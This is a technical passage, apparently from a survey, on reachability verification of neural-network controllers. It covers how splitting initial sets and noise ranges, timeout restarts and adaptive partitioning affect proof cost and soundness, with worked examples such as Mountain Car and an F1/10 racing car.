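Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version of the car without LiDAR, in which the controller receives the exact state and the correct mode. The 90-degree right turn averaged 1.5 branches and 258 seconds per instance, and the 120-degree right turn averaged 1.75 branches and 285 seconds. The branch counts were low even though the pieces of the initial set were at least ten times as wide in each direction, 5 by 6 cm instead of 5 by 5 mm. The comparison strongly suggests that perception caused most of the branching in the full system. It is weaker evidence about the time per branch, because the version without LiDAR also used smaller networks.

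### The cost of uncertainty along the track

The easier version of the problem leaves out the time between controller readings. The controller takes a reading only every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 24 cm in that time, so it may be anywhere in the first 24 cm of a new segment when the controller next runs. To cover these positions, Ivanov and colleagues lengthened the starting area by 25 cm along the track.

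This raised the number of instances per turn from 20 to 1,000. In both versions they cut the starting area into 20 strips across the hallway, and in the full version they also cut each strip into 50 pieces along the track. Each instance also became harder. Averaged over the four turns, the number of branches per instance rose from about 2.5 to 10.4, and the time rose from 2.6 to 9.1 hours.

Multiplying the average times by the number of instances gives totals that the study does not itself report:

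| | Instances for four turns | Total instance-hours (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Without uncertainty along the track | 80 | 208 |
| With uncertainty along the track | 4,000 | about 36,500 |

The total rose by a factor of about 175 because there were 50 times as many instances and the time per instance was 3.5 times as long. An 80-core machine could run all the instances at once without the uncertainty, but would need at least 19 days with it, even if every core were busy throughout.

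It is unclear how much of the extra branching comes from the added width of each piece, which is only 5 mm along the track. In the easier version, every run starts from the same line across the hallway. The full version also covers starting positions up to 25 cm further on, and some of these may be harder to verify regardless of piece size.

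## Splitting the initial set and the noise range

The racing-car instances counted above are pieces of a larger initial set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) gives the basic splitting algorithm. The verifier cuts the initial set into cells, computes each cell's reachable sets up to the horizon, and takes their union at every step. The initial set is safe if every cell is safe, because each starting state lies in at least one cell.

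A verifier can also split the noise range, but this is sound only if the noise stays within one piece throughout a run. This condition does not apply to splitting the initial set.

### What smaller pieces gain

Approximation error usually shrinks faster than the set does. For example, the best straight-line approximation of x² on the interval from 0 to 1 is off by up to 1/8. On the interval from 0 to 0.5, the best line is off by up to 1/32, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. Smooth neural networks behave in much the same way on small sets.

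The effect is strong when the controller works from images. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera with a network that generates an image from the state, and measured where the over-approximation came from in four control problems. For starting boxes with sides 1% as wide as the initial set, the image network and the controller accounted for 36 to 62% of the over-approximation, and the equations of motion for the rest. For boxes with sides 10% as wide, the two networks accounted for 83 to 96%. The images barely change across a small box, so the bounds on the networks are almost exact.

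A narrow set is also less likely to lie across a decision boundary, which means fewer branches.

Flow* uses only one core per instance, but the instances can run in parallel. Because they are independent, they often repeat work on neighbouring pieces that follow nearly the same path. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) avoids some of this repetition for networks checked in isolation. Once the verifier has shown that a combination of neuron states is impossible in a piece, that result still holds when it cuts the piece further, so it can reuse it.

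### The number of pieces and the break-even point

Suppose that uncertain dimension i has width W_i and the verifier cuts it into pieces of width p_i. The number of instances is then

N = (W₁/p₁) × (W₂/p₂) × … × (W_d/p_d).

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) gives the same product for a uniform grid. Halving the pieces in each of the d dimensions multiplies the number of instances by 2^d. The CartPole problem, in which a cart balances a pole, has a four-dimensional state, so each round of halving turns one piece into 16. When Geng, Li and colleagues split the initial set this way, 22% of it was still undecided when their 800-second budget ran out, after more than 13,000 verifier calls.

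If the uncut problem takes time T and each of s pieces takes time t, the total work is s·t. Cutting therefore saves work only if

t < T/s,

that is, if the time per piece falls more than s-fold. Without branching this is hard to achieve, because a narrow set still has to go through every control step and every layer of the network. With branching it can be easy. The table below uses the earlier model, in which decision boundaries are 10 cm apart and a set keeps its width for 50 steps. The initial set is 2 cm wide.

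| Width of a piece | Pieces | Expected branches per piece | Expected branches in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1 | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| 1 cm | 2 | 117 | 235 |
| 0.5 cm | 4 | 11.5 | 46 |
| 0.2 cm | 10 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.1 cm | 20 | 1.6 | 33 |
| 0.05 cm | 40 | 1.3 | 51 |

The first cut reduces the total almost 40-fold. If every branch takes the same amount of computation, the total work is lowest at a width of about 0.2 cm, where an average piece still has 2.7 branches. Below that width, the verifier repeats so many runs that the total rises again, even though branching has almost disappeared.

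Splitting can reduce elapsed time even when it increases total work. With at least s free cores, all the pieces can run at once, and the proof finishes sooner if the slowest piece takes less time than the uncut problem.

The method used on each piece also matters. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes Reach-LP, a method that needs little computation, and tests it on a double integrator, a simple system in which the controller sets the acceleration. With the initial set split into 16 pieces, Reach-LP ran ten times faster than an existing method, Reach-SDP, and gave bounds twice as tight.

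A method can also be too crude for splitting to help. Geng, Li and colleagues tried interval bound propagation, which passes plain intervals through the network and took less than a tenth as long per box as their usual method, linear relaxation. On CartPole, interval bound propagation made 132,689 verifier calls within the budget and settled no part of the initial set, while linear relaxation made 14,481 calls and settled 73%.

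### The small loop in five pieces

The small loop with the noisy sign measurement shows what cutting the initial set can and cannot remove. Its initial set is [0.05, 0.15], each command moves the state by 0.1, and the noise lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Cutting the initial set into five pieces of 0.02 gives:

| x(0) | x(1) | Possible measurements at step 1 | Branches at x(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.07 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 1 |
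| 0.07 to 0.09 | −0.03 to −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.09 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 1 |

The outer two pieces never branch. The first, for example, alternates indefinitely between [−0.05, −0.03] and [0.05, 0.07], and the noise is too small to change the sign of any measurement. These two pieces make up 40% of the initial set, and the verifier can prove the property for them with very little computation.

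Each of the middle three pieces doubles its branches every two steps, as the uncut set did. After 50 steps, each has 33.5 million branches, so the five instances together have about 100 million, and cutting has tripled the work.

Finer pieces would enlarge the easy part of the initial set, but only up to a limit. For starting states between 0.08 and 0.12, the noise alone determines the command at step 1, so pieces in this range branch however small they are.

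### Constant noise and changing noise

Now suppose v is an unknown constant, such as a sensor's calibration error, instead of noise that varies from step to step. The command is −1 whenever x ≥ −v. If v ranges over [−0.02, 0.02], the command is ambiguous for states in a band 0.04 wide. If the verifier takes only the piece with v in [0.01, 0.02], the ambiguous band is 0.01 wide, from −0.02 to −0.01.

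With v constant, each pair of a starting state and a value of v has exactly one trajectory. Splitting the ranges of x(0) and v into pieces of width 0.01 gives 40 instances, and at step 1 the decision boundary x + v = 0 passes through the interior of four of them. With pieces of width 0.001, it passes through the interior of 40 out of 4,000. The share of instances that branch falls towards zero as the pieces get smaller, whereas with changing noise at least 40% of the initial set branches at any piece size.

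To benefit fully, the verifier has to treat v as the same at every step. The standard method, described in *Peak Estimation for Uncertain and Switched Systems* (2021), is to add the constant to the state as a variable that never changes. The noise range then becomes one more dimension of the initial set. Geng, Li and colleagues treat a braking car this way. Its distance and speed are ordinary state variables, and its brake strength and base deceleration are unknown constants, so the verifier splits a four-dimensional initial set.

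A verifier that treats an unknown constant as if it could change at each step still gives a valid proof, but its reachable sets are larger than necessary. If x(0) = 1 and each step multiplies x by the same unknown factor, either 1 or 2, then x(2) is 1 or 4. Letting the factor change between steps adds the impossible value 2. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) notes that many methods for propagating uncertainty have this problem.

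The opposite mistake makes the proof unsound. Suppose the noise can change at every step, and the verifier cuts its range V into pieces V₁, …, V_s and runs each piece to the horizon T. The proofs then cover the noise sequences in

V₁^T ∪ V₂^T ∪ … ∪ V_s^T,

while the safety claim concerns all of V^T. With four pieces and 50 steps, there are 4^50 ways for the noise to move among the pieces, and the four proofs cover only the four in which it never leaves its piece.

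Because of this gap, the proofs could miss a crash. For example, a controller might estimate a car's speed from two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with an error between −0.02 and 0.02 m. If both errors lie in the same 0.01 m piece of that range, the speed estimate is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s. If the error can jump from one end of the range to the other between readings, the estimate can be wrong by 0.4 m/s. The proofs for all four pieces might therefore succeed even if an error of 0.4 m/s would make the car crash.

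Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, met the same restriction when computing the states from which an aircraft can reach a target. They simplified the model by treating some state variables as disturbances, then split the ranges of those disturbances. Each piece had a smaller disturbance range but allowed fewer trajectories. The missing trajectories did not affect soundness in their problem, because they only made the computed set of successful starting states smaller, but in a safety proof any missing trajectory could be unsafe.

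There are sound ways to handle changing noise:

- **Give each step's noise its own dimension.** In *Closing the Loop*, a piece is a box over the initial state and the noise at every step. When the verifier cuts such a box, every trajectory of the original lies in at least one of the parts, so the proof has no gap. But a horizon of 50 steps adds at least 50 dimensions, and halving the noise range in each would give 2^50 pieces, about a quadrillion.
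- **Cut again at every step.** The verifier computes a successor for each piece of the noise range, and all of the successors together form the starting set for the next step. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) applies this pattern to the state space.
- **Leave the noise range whole.** Every instance then allows any noise value at any step, and the verifier cuts only the initial set.

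Cutting again at every step can add error. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) examines an earlier method that rounds the reachable set outwards to whole grid cells after each step. In the paper's illustration, this method marks nine cells as reachable after two steps, although the true set would fit into fewer than three. Later cuts are still worthwhile if the verifier handles them more carefully. With a limit of 96 pieces, *Closing the Loop* reports that cutting later states as well as the initial set made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting the initial set alone, and took 15 to 25% more time.

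Verification methods commonly leave the noise range unsplit. The earlier method that Cai and colleagues examine splits the state space into cells but considers the full range of environments for each one. In their work on regional error bounds, Geng and colleagues split Mountain Car's starting positions into 200 pieces and allowed a new perception error, anywhere within the bounds, at every step.

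### Mountain Car and the racing car in small pieces

Waite and colleagues relied heavily on splitting when they verified Mountain Car and the racing car in 2023. Keeping the noise model separate from the canonical model, which produces the clean measurement, let them use smaller networks and combine several kinds of noise.

The Mountain Car training set contained 82,000 pictures, with one clean picture, 20 with altered contrast and 20 with blur for each of 2,000 positions. The network that generates the clean picture has hidden layers of 50 and 100 neurons. The contrast and blur networks each have one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the position estimator has three layers of 20. A contrast of 1 leaves the picture unchanged, 0 turns it solid grey, and values above 1 strengthen the contrast.

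Waite and colleagues also chained the contrast and blur networks to produce both effects at once. They had trained each network only on clean pictures, so the combined output got worse at high noise levels, and they used narrower noise ranges for this case. They also narrowed the range of starting positions, because the extra network made verification require more computation and the controller is less robust near −0.59.

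They judged the noise models by the resulting position estimates, because pixel differences are a poor guide to how the car will behave. Over 1,000 simulated trajectories, the error stayed below 0.09, or 5% of the range of positions. The proof includes no margin for the difference between real and generated pictures, so it applies only to the generated ones.

For the racing car, Waite and colleagues trained corrupted-ray classifiers of five sizes, partly to find the largest that Verisig could handle. A network with three layers of 100 neurons labelled every ray correctly in 61% of scans, one with five such layers did so in 87%, and one with six layers of 200 neurons did so in all of them. They verified the car with the five-layer classifier, a denoising network with one layer of 100 neurons, and one of the controllers from the 2019 study.

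In simulations with this classifier and no denoiser, that controller completed 92% of runs safely, compared with 90% in the real hallway. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the classifier on all the real runs, leaving none for a separate test. For some scans, the modelled and real versions led to steering commands up to 30 degrees apart, the full steering range.

Verisig proved every instance safe. The times below are averages per instance, converted from seconds, and the share spent on the neural networks is calculated from the reported times.

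| System | Starting range | Noise range | Instances | Hours | Time spent on networks | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, contrast | −0.59 to −0.4 | 0.3 to 2 | 816 | 13.4 | 54% | 1.26 |
| Mountain Car, blur | −0.59 to −0.4 | 0 to 0.3 | 2,057 | 17.4 | 48% | 1.02 |
| Mountain Car, composite | −0.55 to −0.4 | contrast 0.5 to 2, blur 0 to 0.15 | 1,272 | 17.1 | 54% | 1.38 |
| F1/10 car | 20 cm across the hallway | set by the classifier | 8,236 | 3.0 | 42% | 6.88 |

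The instances ran in parallel on a server with 95 cores and 500 GB of memory, except for the blur instances, which ran on a computing cluster. Waite and colleagues attribute the longer times for blur than for contrast to this difference in hardware.

### Which ranges the study cut

The initial pieces were 0.00025 wide for Mountain Car and 0.000025 m wide for the racing car. The study's main text describes the Mountain Car pieces as parts of both the initial set and the noise range, but its appendix mentions only the initial set.

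The number of instances supports the appendix. Cutting only the initial set gives 0.19 / 0.00025 = 760 pieces each for contrast and blur, 600 for the composite case and 8,000 for the racing car. The reported totals are higher because the team replaced any instance that ran for more than 24 hours with five smaller ones. Each replacement adds four instances, which fits every total except the one for blur. Cutting the contrast range into pieces of 0.00025 as well would have produced 6,800 pieces of that range and more than five million instances. Each instance therefore almost certainly covered the whole noise range.

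The study is unclear about whether the noise can change during a run. In the general problem statement, the noise strength is δ_k, and the time index would allow it to change at every step. In the appendix's description of the full Mountain Car loop, the noise strength has no time index, so it is constant. The safest reading is that the study proves Mountain Car safe for any contrast or blur in the stated range that stays the same throughout the run. This would not cover changes during the run, such as those caused by a cloud passing over the sun.

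The question does not arise for the racing car, because its noise model is a deterministic classifier with no variable strength. Every run also starts at the same distance along the hallway and with the same heading. Each starting position across the hallway therefore leads to only one sequence of outcomes.

This makes the average of 6.88 branches surprising for pieces at most 25 micrometres wide. If all those branches were real, the sequence of outcomes would change at least 5.88 times within an average piece. Over all 8,236 instances, that is about 48,000 changes, or one every 4 micrometres across the hallway. The classifier labels 21 rays at each of 70 steps. If it caused all the changes, each of these 1,470 labels would flip about 33 times, on average, as the starting position moved through 20 cm. More likely, many of the branches are spurious and come from over-approximation error that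 builds up during the run. Smaller pieces reduce that error only indirectly, and Waite and colleagues had to cut some pieces down to a single micrometre.

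## Restarting on timeout and choosing where to split

The one-micrometre pieces in the racing-car proof came from restarts. Waite and colleagues began with pieces of 25 micrometres and cut further where a run took too long. As an algorithm, their rule is:

1. Put all the starting pieces in a queue.
2. Take a piece from the queue and run the verifier on it for up to 24 hours.
3. If the run proves the piece safe, mark the piece as done.
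4. If the run has not finished after 24 hours, discard it, cut the piece into five and put the five parts in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

An empty queue means every starting state lies in a piece the verifier has proved safe. Two rounds of cutting reduce a piece from 25 micrometres to 5 and then to 1, so no racing-car piece was restarted more than twice.

The published rule covers only runs that reach the time limit. A run can also end early without a proof because its computed set overlaps the unsafe states. Splitting the piece makes sense in that case too, since a narrower piece leads to less approximation error.

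### What a timeout indicates and what it costs

A timeout is a warning sign that takes no extra analysis to detect. Finished racing-car instances averaged 3.0 hours and 6.88 branches, or about 26 minutes per branch. At that rate, 24 hours is enough for about 55 branches. An instance still running after 24 hours has probably either branched far more than usual or developed sets so wide that each step takes longer and more branches are likely.

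For Mountain Car with contrast noise, just three branches would exceed the same limit if they separated early. Instances averaged 13.4 hours and 1.26 branches, or almost 11 hours per branch.

Each restart discards 24 hours of computation, including any branches the verifier had already finished. It also delays the proof, because if a piece is restarted twice, its final runs begin at least 48 hours after the first run started.

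Whether restarting at the 24-hour mark helps depends on how much longer the run would have taken, which is unknown at that point. Mountain Car instances with both contrast and blur averaged 17.1 hours. Suppose that one of them would have finished after 25 hours, and that each of its five parts takes the average time. The restart then increases the total computation from 25 hours to about 109. If the original run would have taken 200 hours, the same restart saves about 91 hours of computation, and with five free cores the proof finishes after about 41 hours.

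### Unsafe starting states

If a piece contains a starting state from which the car crashes, the verifier can't prove that piece safe. After every cut, at least one part still contains that state, so the queue never empties, and the verifier can spend another 24 hours on such a part in each round.

Simulation should therefore come first, because a single simulated crash shows that the system is unsafe. Random simulations can still miss a small unsafe region. If a share q of the initial set leads to a crash, the chance that n simulations all miss it is (1 − q)^n. With 1,000 simulations, this is about 0.004% for q = 1%, but 37% for q = 0.1%. If the noise can change at every step, the simulations must also try different noise sequences, and random sampling may never produce the worst sequence.

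Whenever CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, cannot prove a piece safe, it searches that piece for a counterexample before splitting it, and stops the whole proof if it finds one. A minimum width also prevents an unsafe state from keeping a verifier running forever. In the image-based study by Geng, Li and colleagues, the verifier stops splitting at a set width and reports the remaining cells as unknown.

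### When the number of runs stays finite

Suppose that a fraction p of runs times out at every level, and that the verifier cuts each unfinished piece into r parts. One starting piece leads on average to rp runs at the next level, (rp)² at the one after, and so on. The total is

1 + rp + (rp)² + … = 1/(1 − rp),

which is finite only if rp is below 1. For r = 5 and a 24-hour limit, the averages per starting piece are:

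| Share that times out (p) | Runs | Timeouts | Hours discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.19 | 20 | 3.8 | 91 |
| 0.20 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Going from 15% to 19% multiplies the number of runs by five.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, prove a related bound for a restart scheme for checking single networks. Every timeout creates r new runs, so a finished proof with one starting piece and t timeouts has rt + 1 runs. The share that timed out is t/(rt + 1), which is below 1/r.

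The bound holds for every finished proof, even an extremely long one, so it cannot predict whether a proof will finish. It also counts runs rather than hours. If 19 out of 100 runs time out after 24 hours and the other 81 finish in one hour each, the timeouts take up 85% of the computing time.

In practice, p usually falls as the pieces get smaller. In the earlier model with decision boundaries 10 cm apart, a set 1 cm wide has 117 expected branches after 50 steps, and each fifth of it has 2.7. The average number of runs can then stay low even if the first-round timeout rate is well above 20%. If half of the starting pieces time out, followed by 10% of their parts, 2% in the next round and so on, the average is 4.9 runs per starting piece.

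Branches caused by noise do not disappear in this way. In the small loop with the noisy sign measurement, every piece that contains starting states between 0.08 and 0.12 has millions of branches after 50 steps. If all such pieces time out, the restart rule gives:

| Width of a piece | Runs | Timeouts | Share that times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.004 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
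| 0.0008 | 55 | 51 | 93% |
| 0.00016 | 255 | 251 | 98% |

The first cut helps because it separates out the starting states that never branch. After that, the timeout rate climbs towards 100%, because the remaining pieces lie almost entirely in the range where the noise determines the command. By the last row, the verifier has discarded more than 7,600 hours of computation, and 40% of the initial set is still unproved. When nearly all the parts of a restarted piece time out, width is probably not causing the timeouts, and further restarts are unlikely to help.

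### Restarts in the 2023 case studies

Waite and colleagues do not report how many restarts they needed, but the number can be estimated from their instance counts. For Mountain Car with contrast noise, they report 816 instances, 56 more than the 760 starting pieces. If restarts account for all of the extra instances, there were 14 restarts.

The figures below follow from the same inference if every discarded run lasted 24 hours and the reported average times exclude those runs.

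| System | Starting pieces | Reported instances | Inferred restarts | Share of runs that timed out | Share of computing time discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, contrast | 760 | 816 | 14 | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mountain Car, composite | 600 | 1,272 | 168 | 11.7% | 16% |
| F1/10 car | 8,000 | 8,236 | 59 | 0.7% | 5% |

For blur, 324 restarts would give 2,056 instances, one fewer than the study reports. A counting error might explain the difference, but those runs used a different computing cluster and may have followed a slightly different procedure.

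The composite case came closest to not finishing. If all 168 restarts happened in the first round, 28% of the starting pieces timed out. If that rate had held in every round, the number of runs would have grown without limit, but the proof finished because smaller pieces were easier to verify.

For the racing car, the totals do not show how quickly the timeout rate fell. Anywhere from 10 to 58 of the 59 restarts could have happened in the first round, so the share of second-round runs that timed out could range from less than 1% to 98%.

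The racing car had the most branches per instance but the lowest timeout rate. Its average running time was far below the limit, whereas the composite Mountain Car instances took 17.1 hours on average even with little branching. The restart count is therefore a poor measure of branching unless the ordinary running time is also known.

### Time limits that grow

Split-and-Conquer, the restart scheme of Wu and colleagues, is part of Marabou, a tool that checks whether a single network can produce a forbidden output. Marabou splits the problem into as many pieces as there are processors and gives each piece a short time limit. If a piece times out, Marabou splits it into four and multiplies the limit by 1.5.

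The first time limit, in seconds, is 10% of the number of neurons in the network. For an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, that would be 30 seconds, followed by 45, 67.5 and about 101. Along any branch of splits, the time lost to earlier timeouts is less than twice the current limit.

The longer limits also make the condition for a finite cost stricter. If every run uses its full limit, the expected time is finite only when

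r · p · F < 1,

where F is the factor by which the limit grows. With r = 4 and F = 1.5, the timeout rate must stay below one in six instead of one in four. The longer limit should itself lower the rate, however, because each run has more time to finish.

Given enough time, Marabou can decide any query about the networks it supports, so the scheme is guaranteed to terminate under modest assumptions. Termination is not guaranteed with reachability tools such as Flow*, because their over-approximation may leave a safe piece unproved however long they run.

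The choice of cut affects elapsed time as well as total work. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one cut gives halves that take 10 and 300 seconds to solve, and another gives halves that take 150 and 160. Both cuts need 310 seconds of computation, but two processors working in parallel finish the first pair in 300 seconds and the second in 160. Wu and colleagues also found many cuts that left one or both halves about as hard as the original problem, or harder.

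Cutting the input range worked well on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. Marabou solved 175 of 180 problems with input cuts on eight cores, compared with 141 without cuts on one core. The same method worked poorly on image networks with 128 to 2,048 inputs, because narrowing the range of one pixel barely narrows the range of images. It solved 241 of 500 problems on those networks, compared with 326 without cuts.

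Marabou did better on the image networks when it split on the state of a neuron, solving 384 of the 500 problems. The networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Marabou created one subproblem for each case, so that the neuron is linear in both.

Wu and colleagues also compared Marabou with Neurify, a tool that splits much sooner. Neurify solved some problems very quickly but hardly any after 1,500 seconds, probably because the number of pieces had grown exponentially. The best version of Marabou solved 574 of the 680 problems, and Neurify solved 533. Waiting for a timeout before splitting took longer on easy problems but allowed more of the hard ones to finish.

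### Cutting before a timeout

A verifier can avoid many timeouts if it estimates in advance where a split will help. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, use simulations to make this estimate. At each control step, they run the controller network on sample inputs and find the interval that contains all the sampled outputs. They then use interval arithmetic to bound the outputs for the whole input set.

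Suppose the sampled outputs lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A piece whose computed bounds are 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't need to be split, because the final bounds have to cover 0.2 to 0.8 regardless. If the bounds are 0.6 to 1.1, the verifier halves the piece and recomputes the bounds, repeating this until they fall within the sampled range or the piece is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

Xiang and colleagues tested the cutting method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from its two joint angles. Uniform cutting needed 16,384 pieces and 4.43 seconds. The simulation-guided method reached the same bounds with 397 pieces in 0.14 seconds.

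*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents a verifier that decides when to split a box of states by estimating how much it will grow. At the start of a control step, the verifier computes the box for a small part of the step, such as the first tenth. If the box grows by a factor C in that tenth, the verifier predicts growth by C^10 over the full step. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the verifier returns to the start of the step and halves the box in every dimension.

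For example, take a box 0.15 m wide that grows by 5% in the first tenth of a step. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.05^10 = 1.63 over the full step, to a width of 0.24 m. If the limit is 0.2 m, the verifier cuts the box in two, and each half should end up about 0.12 m wide if it grows at the same rate. The verifier loses only the work from a tenth of one control step, whereas a timeout discards 24 hours of work.

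Their error bound explains when these cuts help. At time t, the distance between the computed bounds and a true trajectory is at most

e^(ct) · w + a(t) · E + b(t) · D,

where w is the initial uncertainty, E the error in the bounds on the network, D the size of the disturbance range, and c the rate at which the computed set expands. The factors a(t) and b(t) depend on c and on how sensitive the system is to its commands and disturbances. If c is negative, the initial uncertainty dies out. Cutting the box reduces w and often E, but D stays the same, so noise sets a floor that no amount of cutting the state can remove.

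The table compares methods on the double integrator over five steps. For each method, it shows the more precise of the two settings that Harapanahalli and colleagues tried.

| Method | Seconds | Area of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided cuts | 0.83 | 0.0075 |
| Uniform cuts with the same bounding method | 1.47 | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP with 16 uniform pieces | 3.15 | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP with simulation-guided cuts | 2.16 | 0.088 |
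| Branch-and-bound with Lipschitz constants | 3.68 | 0.012 |

Simulation-guided cutting worked very well for the robot arm but badly here. Its final set was almost nine times as large as the one from uniform cuts with Reach-LP. In the quicker setting, it was slower and looser than uniform cutting. Its advantage on a single network evidently does not always carry over to a closed loop, where error builds up between steps.

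Contraction-guided cutting helped less on a vehicle model with four state variables. In the more precise setup, it took 3.3 seconds instead of 4.3, and the final volume was 2% smaller.

*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) uses adaptive splitting to verify contraction, the property that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. The method splits any cell of the state space if it cannot prove contraction over the whole cell. Its interval bounds become exact as the cells shrink towards single points.

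### A method that can stop at any time

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool that discards no work. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the outcome can change when the starting state changes by a given amount.

Suppose a car's final distance from a wall is 3 m when it starts at position 0 and 2 m when it starts at position 1, and that this distance changes by at most 4 m per unit of starting position. The lowest possible distance for starts in between is 0.5 m, at position 0.625, so DeepNNC simulates that position next. If the result is 1.5 m, the lowest possible distance on both sides rises to 1 m. Three simulations then prove that the car ends at least 0.8 m from the wall, as required, for every start between 0 and 1.

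Stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound. In tests on benchmark controllers, DeepNNC was on average 56 times faster than a later version of Verisig. However, the proof depends on the Lipschitz constant being large enough. DeepNNC estimates it from the slopes between simulated points and adds a safety factor, so a steep change between those points could make the bound wrong.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

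Geng, Li and colleagues give two reasons a cell can remain unproved. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no verifier can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe. A loose cell contains only safe or only unsafe starting states, but the computed set is too wide to prove which.

To tell them apart, they simulate 1,000 trajectories and measure the margin by which each one satisfies or violates the property. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts this margin for other starting states and estimates its own uncertainty. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, they treat the cell as mixed and split it along the dimension in which the prediction varies most.

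When a cell's bounds are loose, the verifier tries halving each dimension in turn. It simulates one trajectory from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two trajectories at every step. It then splits the cell along the dimension with the largest total. In CartPole, for example, the cart's velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes where the cart appears in later images and therefore how the controller acts, so splitting along velocity can tighten the bounds considerably.

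The statistical model also orders the work so that the verifier first tries large cells it is likely to settle. A poor prediction wastes time but cannot make the result unsound, because every verdict still comes from a computed reachable set. Within the same 800 seconds, the method reduced the undecided share of CartPole's initial set from 22% to 8%. It was the only cutting rule in the study to settle 90% of the set.

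CLIPPER, from September 2026, has more options for what to split. It can split the initial state, a later state or the input range of a neuron. It computes how strongly the final bound depends on each, then splits the one with the largest effect, usually at the midpoint.

In a set of 12 competition problems, eight had properties that hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. CORA, the best of the other tools, proved five and was faster on three of those. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool in the comparison could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem.

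### Which rules work at a decision boundary

Restart on timeout is the only one of these closed-loop rules that has a published test on a loop with discrete perception outputs, the racing car with its corrupted-ray classifier. The rule doesn't require knowing where the decision boundaries are, because extra branches increase the running time. A limit on the number of branches would give an earlier warning than the timeout, but Waite and colleagues do not report trying one.

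The other rules have difficulty when the controller's output jumps. In the small loop, simulations of the controller would return both −1 and +1, so the method of Xiang and colleagues would accept every command from −1 to +1 without splitting. The result is sound, but the next set would run from −0.15 to 0.15 and include the gap between the two branches.

Contraction-guided cutting would treat the two commands as rapid growth and keep halving the box. Halving does not help where the noise determines the command, so the verifier would continue to its depth limit. DeepNNC cannot handle a jump at all, because the slope grows without limit as the positions on either side of the jump get closer. If a LiDAR reading changes from 1.25 to 5 m between two positions a millimetre apart, the slope is 3,750.

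The action-based score of Geng, Li and colleagues should at least respond to a jump, because two simulated trajectories on opposite sides of a boundary produce different actions. But the cut goes through the middle of the cell, and the boundary may be elsewhere. The study did not test this because all its controllers had continuous outputs.

Tools for single networks can cut on the decision itself. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) does this for networks whose neurons output only a sign. One piece contains the inputs that make a chosen neuron positive, and the other contains those that make it negative. To find a balanced cut, the method uses the polarity measure of Wu and colleagues. For a neuron whose input lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, the polarity is

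(a + b)/(b − a).

A value near 0 means the two cases cover ranges of similar size. CLIPPER's neuron cuts work similarly within a closed loop, but its system model has one set of equations of motion and no separate modes.

A closed-loop verifier could apply the idea to the initial set by cutting it where the decisions change. In the small loop, those cuts fall just below 0.08 and at 0.12. The two outer pieces then never branch, and together they cover 60% of the initial set. If the verifier instead cuts the set into five equal parts, the branch-free parts cover 40%. In the middle piece, the command still depends on the noise, and a further cut on that decision only reproduces the two branches the verifier already had.

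## Merging branches that overlap

Cutting cannot remove branches that noise causes, but a verifier can merge them by replacing several branches with one set that encloses them all. Merging loses little precision when the branches overlap, as they do at every second step of the small loop with the noisy sign measurement.

At step 1, the loop's state lies in [−0.05, 0.05]. At step 2, the branches are [−0.12, −0.05] and [0.05, 0.12), and at step 3 they are [−0.02, 0.05] and [−0.05, 0.02). Together, the two sets at step 3 cover exactly the same interval as at step 1, so merging them adds no unreachable states. Because the loop follows the same rules at every step, the sets then repeat forever. The verifier can stop at step 3 with a proof that covers every later step, instead of following 33.5 million branches to step 50.

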